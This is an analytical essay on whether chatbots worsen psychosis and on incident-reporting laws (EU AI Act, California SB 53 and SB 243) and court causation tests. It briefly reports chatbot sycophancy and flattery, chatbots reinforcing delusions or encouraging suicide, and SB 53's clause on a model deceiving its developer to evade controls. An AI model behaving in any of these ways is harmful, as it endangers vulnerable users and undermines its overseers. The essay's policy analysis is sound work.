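One-time surveys can suggest that symptoms rise with AI use without showing which leads to the other. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, 10.3% of 20,847 people used generative AI every day, and their odds of at least moderate depression were 30% higher than other people's. If 20% of the others were depressed, about 24.5% of daily users would be. Loneliness or unemployment could easily produce a difference of that size by leading to both daily use and depression. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) asked about psychosis more directly, but it was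 also a one-time survey.

Experimental evidence doesn't support the case against chatbots, at least for depression. In the three-week trial by Kuta and colleagues, depressive symptoms fell among people assigned to ordinary ChatGPT compared with people assigned to nothing. But a chatbot could help moderately unhappy volunteers and still harm someone who is becoming psychotic, so this result is only weak evidence against the Danish and Vanderbilt cases.

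On balance, the evidence makes it credible that chatbots worsen delusions in some people who are already ill or becoming ill. The evidence that they cause psychosis in healthy people is much weaker, and no figure for how often either happens is supported. JCOTS reached a similar view of emotional harms in general, finding little evidence that chatbots cause them at the population level. For harm through advice, the mechanism is often known, but there is no figure for how many users do something dangerous that they would not have done without the chatbot.

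Researchers could get better evidence by studying changes to the chatbots. Becoming ill may lead a user to chat for longer, but it doesn't affect when a company replaces the model. With users' consent, researchers could link the dates of such changes to hospital admissions and check whether admissions for psychosis rose or fell among users but not among similar non-users. The sycophantic GPT-4o update lasted only a few days, which is probably too short for any effect to show up in hospital data. The switch to GPT-5 in August 2025 would be a better test, because it changed the default model for hundreds of millions of people and lasted.

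## Who must report, and how much proof of cause is required

Chatbot companies hold much of the information that researchers lack, including user numbers, the dates of model changes and the conversations. Reporting laws determine whether companies must share any of it. These laws differ most in how strong the link between a product and a harm must be before a company has to report.

### Reporting on suspicion

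Drug companies must report reactions even when there is little proof that the drug caused them. The 15-day deadline for serious, unexpected reactions applies as soon as a patient or relative reports one, even if the company's own doctors blame something else. Similarly, US rules require a medical device manufacturer to report when it has information reasonably suggesting that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury.

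A higher threshold could leave harms unreported. Suppose that, of a million chatbot users, 100 would have become psychotic this year anyway, and the chatbot causes psychosis in another 50. If nothing distinguishes the 150 cases, the chance that the chatbot caused any one of them is 50/150, or 33%. A company that had to report only cases in which its chatbot was more likely than not the cause would report none of them. In general, the share of users' cases that a product caused is (*R* − 1)/*R*, where *R* is the users' risk divided by their risk without the product. That share exceeds one half only if the product more than doubles the risk.

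In practice, transcripts would make some cases look stronger than others, so the company might report a few, but too few for a regulator to notice a problem. If companies had to report suspected cases, the regulator would receive every case that somebody blames on the chatbot, including many coincidences, and would have to look for a pattern.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union AI Act's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report a serious incident as soon as they establish a causal link with their system, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The report is normally due at the latest 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but the limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement of the law or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that needs more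 time can send an incomplete report first.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) seems to make "reasonable likelihood" a stricter test than the similar-sounding "reasonable possibility" in drug rules. It treats an incident as causal if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. On that reading, a company could leave out all 150 cases in the example. The draft uses both "reasonably likely" and "more probable" without explaining the difference, so the final text could still set a lower threshold.

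The Act also defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. A company that has not decided what caused a harm might therefore argue that it does not yet know of a serious incident, so the 15 days for reporting have not begun.

Other parts of the draft would suit chatbot harms. It covers indirect causes, such as software that misreads a scan and leads a doctor to give the wrong treatment. Harm through a chatbot's advice is close to this. The draft excludes harm from unexpected use but includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that people will ask a chatbot about their medicines. Its list of serious harms includes psychological disease that stops someone functioning from day to day, so a delusion treated at home could count as serious without a special judgement by a doctor.

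The draft would also help investigators who want to replay a conversation, because a provider must inform the authorities before it changes a system in a way that could affect the investigation. The European Commission counts software updates and altered logs as such changes, so a chatbot company would have to notify the authorities before retiring the version that a user who died had been talking to.

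However, ordinary chatbots fall outside Article 73. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, summarises the high-risk areas, which include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, but not general conversation or companionship. A chatbot that screens job applicants could be high-risk while the same company's consumer chatbot is not. A therapy chatbot that counts as a medical device could also be high-risk, but its maker would report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. The maker would report injuries to patients under the device rules.

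The start date has also moved. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It does not name Article 73 among the postponed rules, and an online copy of the European Union's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026 as its start date. But the postponed rules include the ones that define "high-risk", so providers have nothing to report until those rules apply. Latvijas Banka also gives the later dates for the reporting duty, and still lists the guidance as a draft.

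Article 55 matters more for a product like ChatGPT. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, which probably includes those behind the most popular chatbots. Their providers must report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under the Commission's template, providers first give the likely cause, then the definitive one in a final report, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

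That order is sensible, because nobody knows the cause of a suicide within days. But a company that decides its chatbot did not lead to the death may file no report, and no outsider would see how it decided. Researchers may not see the reports that companies do file, either. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that reports under Articles 55 and 73 go to different authorities, with no duty to combine or publish them.

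### Catastrophes and crisis referrals

California's SB 53 applies to the developers of the most advanced models. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of "critical safety incident" it covers:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
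- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Developers have 15 days to tell the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, uses the same definition. An earlier version required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

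The deception clause does not require injury. A developer would have to report a model that dangerously deceived its engineers but hurt nobody, and would not have to report a chatbot that encouraged one teenager to kill himself. The chatbot has not escaped anyone's control, and one death does not meet the law's definition of a catastrophe. Legislators wrote these laws for rare disasters, so they are poorly suited to finding harm to individual users.

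California's law on companion chatbots, *CA SB243*, is much closer to the subject. From 1 July 2027, companies that run such chatbots must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. The office must then publish data from the reports, according to *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*, a summary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

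SB 243's reporting duty has no causal threshold because companies report how often their software issued crisis referrals, not individual harms. These counts are hard to interpret. If two companies have ten million users each, and one reports 50,000 referrals and the other 500, the first may have more users in distress, a better detection system, or a system that flags harmless messages such as song lyrics. The second may be missing thousands of people in distress, and a company whose chatbot missed every sign of danger would report zero.

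Another version of the bill would have produced more useful figures. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, it would have required companies to count how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject. The second count is the closest any of these laws came to measuring what the product does. That version also required independent audits, which would have made both counts easier to trust.

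It is unclear whether SB 243 covers ChatGPT. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with some exemptions. ChatGPT can remember earlier chats, and Ms A gave hers a name and used it as a therapist, so it seems to fit that description. But another analysis from the California Legislature contrasts "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with Replika and Character.AI, which their makers sell as companions.

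### Reporting through medicine

The FDA's advisers on digital health met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. If the agency authorised such a device, its maker would have to report any death or serious injury that the device may have contributed to. The discussion concerned products meant for medical use, so it did not provide a way to report harms from general-purpose chatbots.

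Britain's Yellow Card scheme rightly requires only a suspicion of cause, but it is for medicines, medical devices and similar health products. Like the French centres, it could accept a report of an overdose that followed a chatbot's advice, but someone who developed delusions while talking to a chatbot would have no medicine or device to name.

ECRI, an American patient safety non-profit, has collected reports of device problems since 1972. It extended its network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). ECRI asks clinicians and health systems to report any incident in which an AI tool "may have contributed" to an error, even if somebody caught the error before it reached a patient. Reporting is voluntary and confidential. Staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found, which gives busy clinicians a reason to send another.

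ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to give a rate for American hospitals. Still, the share who were unsure points to a problem for any voluntary scheme, because people don't report errors they cannot recognise.

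ECRI's scheme is for tools used in patient care, and a chatbot that a patient uses at home is not clearly one of them. A psychiatrist who admitted someone like Ms A could send a report anyway. ECRI could easily remove the doubt by saying it wants such reports.

The invented case of Paul shows how much depends on which reporting rules apply. His sister blames the chatbot for his relapse, and a cautious assessor would call the link "possible".

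| Rules | Would the company have to report Paul's case? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Drug rules, if the chatbot were a medicine | Yes, within 15 days if the reaction was unexpected | He went to hospital, and his sister suspects the product |
| US device rules, if it were a medical device | Probably | It may have contributed, though someone must decide whether his illness was a "serious injury" |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | A consumer chatbot is not high-risk |
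| AI Act, Article 55 | Only if the company accepts that its model led to the illness | A "possible" link may not be enough |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | One man's relapse is not a catastrophe, a security breach or a loss of control |
| SB 243 | No | Companies count crisis referrals, not illnesses |
| ECRI's network | No, but his psychiatrist could choose to | Reporting is voluntary |

### Recalls and wider reporting duties

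Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, wants regulators to treat companion chatbots as a public health problem. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) describes three layers of harm: missing guardrails, addictive design, and damage to social skills, especially children's. Bernstein would have medical device law judge a product by its impact instead of its intended purpose, so that a product with serious effects on health would fall under health regulation whatever its maker says it is for.

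Companies would have to show before release that a companion chatbot stays within guardrails, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. After release, they would have to report adverse effects and changes in use, such as in the hours people spend with the chatbot. Bernstein also asks whether organisations that provide chatbots, such as schools with AI tutors, should report what they see.

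The most urgent tool in Bernstein's plan is the power to recall a product. Carmakers already do some recalls through software updates, and a chatbot company could disable a harmful feature the same way. A recalled chatbot could return once its maker had fixed it. Bernstein therefore argues that bills to keep minors away from companion chatbots, such as the federal GUARD Act, are recalls rather than bans. She expects regulators to use the power rarely, because in other industries the threat of a compulsory recall leads most companies to act voluntarily.

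Her proposal would close the largest gap in the current rules, the exemption for products with no declared medical purpose. She says it would not require expanding the FDA's authority. That seems optimistic, because US law defines a device by its intended use and Congress would probably have to change the definition. She leaves open whether the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body should hold the recall power.

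Bernstein does not say how strong the evidence of cause must be before a recall. She writes that some companion chatbots "induce psychosis", which goes further than the studies of psychiatric records, where most of the affected patients were already ill. A recall that affected hundreds of millions of people would need such a standard, whereas approval before release can work without one because the company has to show that its product is safe. The drug system suggests a reasonable scale, in which suspicion is enough for a report, a pattern of reports is enough for an investigation, and withdrawal requires stronger evidence or very grave harm.

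A recall could also hurt people. At a Brookings panel on the proposal, *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026), health law scholar Sara Gerke compared losing access to a chatbot with withdrawal from drugs or alcohol. Bernstein notes that users have been very distressed when companies changed their companions, and takes this as a reason to act before more people become attached. She is probably right about the timing. For people already attached, a regulator should phase the change in where it safely can and collect reports of what happens, as it would for a medicine that is hard to stop.

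CSET and the OECD would build reporting around AI in general rather than health. According to Sidhu and colleagues, CSET's researchers want companies to report near misses and all incidents, however mild, and want the public to be able to report voluntarily. The OECD offers its 29 criteria as a common format for reports. This approach would capture lost savings and other harms that a medical regulator would ignore. Collecting mild cases also helps when a harm looks trivial in one person but affects millions.

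Reports from users would be essential. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were technical failures on the companies' own systems, and monitors would surely miss a larger share of illnesses, which happen in homes and hospitals. Reports of illness would still need the medical fields that AI-specific forms lack.

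### Objections to a reporting duty

A duty to report suspected harms would require a company to act only when somebody who knew about a case told it that its chatbot may have contributed. A company could object that a general-purpose chatbot is no more a health product than a search engine is, but Allan Brooks's email to OpenAI about severe psychological harm would have triggered this duty whatever ChatGPT's purpose. A company could also object that thousands of ChatGPT's users would die by suicide every month even if the chatbot had no effect, and that no company could investigate them all. That is a good argument against having to report every user's death, but it doesn't apply to a duty limited to suspected cases.

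An industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed SB 243, according to an analysis from the California Legislature, while the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics and Common Sense Media supported it. A common complaint about monitoring products after release is how much work it takes. Bernstein replies that companies already collect the data for advertising and for training their models, and can automate much of the analysis. This is convincing for hours of use and message counts. But a company usually doesn't know that a user went to hospital, so families and doctors would have to report such outcomes.

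In the United States, companies can also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech, or that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post, covers them. Bernstein answers that courts have so far declined to treat companion chatbots' output as protected speech, but she cites only one case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a trial judge declined to do so at an early stage. The question is therefore far from settled. Her better argument is that regulation can target design features, such as flattery that keeps people talking, rather than particular opinions.

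The speech objection is much stronger against a recall than against a reporting duty, because a reporting duty does not restrict what the chatbot can say. But courts sometimes limit what a government can force a company to say, so a form that asked for dates, versions and what the reporter described would be legally safer than one that made the company state that its product had caused a death.

Privacy is the hardest objection to answer, because a strict duty to detect harm would push companies to read more of their users' intimate conversations. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover identities even after a company has disguised the data. California addresses this by keeping personal information out of SB 243 reports, which protects users but also prevents anyone from assessing individual cases.

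Drug reporting offers a better compromise, in which a patient or relative decides whether to report, the report includes the medical details, and the regulator keeps them confidential. The chatbot company could then preserve that one conversation without searching everyone else's. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the AI Office can already order a company to keep data the Office needs for an investigation. This approach would miss people who have nobody to report for them, but that loss seems worth accepting.

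Companies may also fear that a report will be used as evidence against them. According to act legal, the European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Legislators elsewhere could adopt the same rule, because a company that expects a lawsuit has an incentive to decide that its chatbot was not involved.

### The but-for test in court

Families can already sue. SB 243 lets people sue over injuries caused by a violation (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026), and others rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Bernstein's brief, published nine months later, cites their complaint but no ruling on what caused Adam's death.

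A court deciding such a case would normally apply the "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct. The family has to show that, more likely than not, it would not have happened. California courts usually ask juries whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which normally includes the but-for test. The legal standard and the clinical category "probable" are easy to confuse, but they can give opposite answers.

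| | Civil court | WHO-UMC "probable" |
|---|---|---|
| What may have caused the harm | Something the company did wrong | Exposure to the product |
| Compared with | The company acting properly, for example by selling a safer chatbot | No exposure |
| Other causes | May have contributed too | Must be unlikely to explain the event |
| What happened after stopping | Useful evidence, but not required | Must be clinically reasonable |
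| Result | Liable or not liable | A category that assessors can revise |

Clinicians and juries differ most in how they treat other causes. If Adam Raine's medical records showed a long depression, a clinician might rate the chatbot's role no higher than "possible", because depression alone could explain the suicide. A jury could accept that he was depressed and still find that he would have lived if ChatGPT had steered him to his parents, because depression and the chatbot's replies can both be but-for causes of the same death.

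Conversely, a clinician might judge that a chatbot probably worsened a man's delusions, while a court finds that the company did nothing wrong or that a safer version would have made no difference. Defendants in suicide cases also often argue that they are not responsible because the person's own act caused the death. No causality scale addresses that argument, which is about who should answer for a death.

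A user would not win a case on statistics alone if the increase in risk was modest. In the earlier example, the chatbot made 50 of the 150 users ill, so there is a 33% chance that it caused any one user's illness, and all 150 could lose. Each would need further evidence, such as a transcript in which the delusion first appears in the chatbot's reply.

Juries can reach a verdict on this kind of evidence. In March 2026, one found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a minor to social media and harming her. Bernstein treats the verdict as a sign that courts will judge harmful design as a product defect. The verdict rested on evidence about one young woman, so it does not show how often such harm occurs or establish what effects chatbots have. A settlement is even less informative, because a company can pay without anyone deciding what caused the harm. Incident databases should record verdicts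 and settlements in a separate field, and change the clinical category only if the case reveals new medical evidence.
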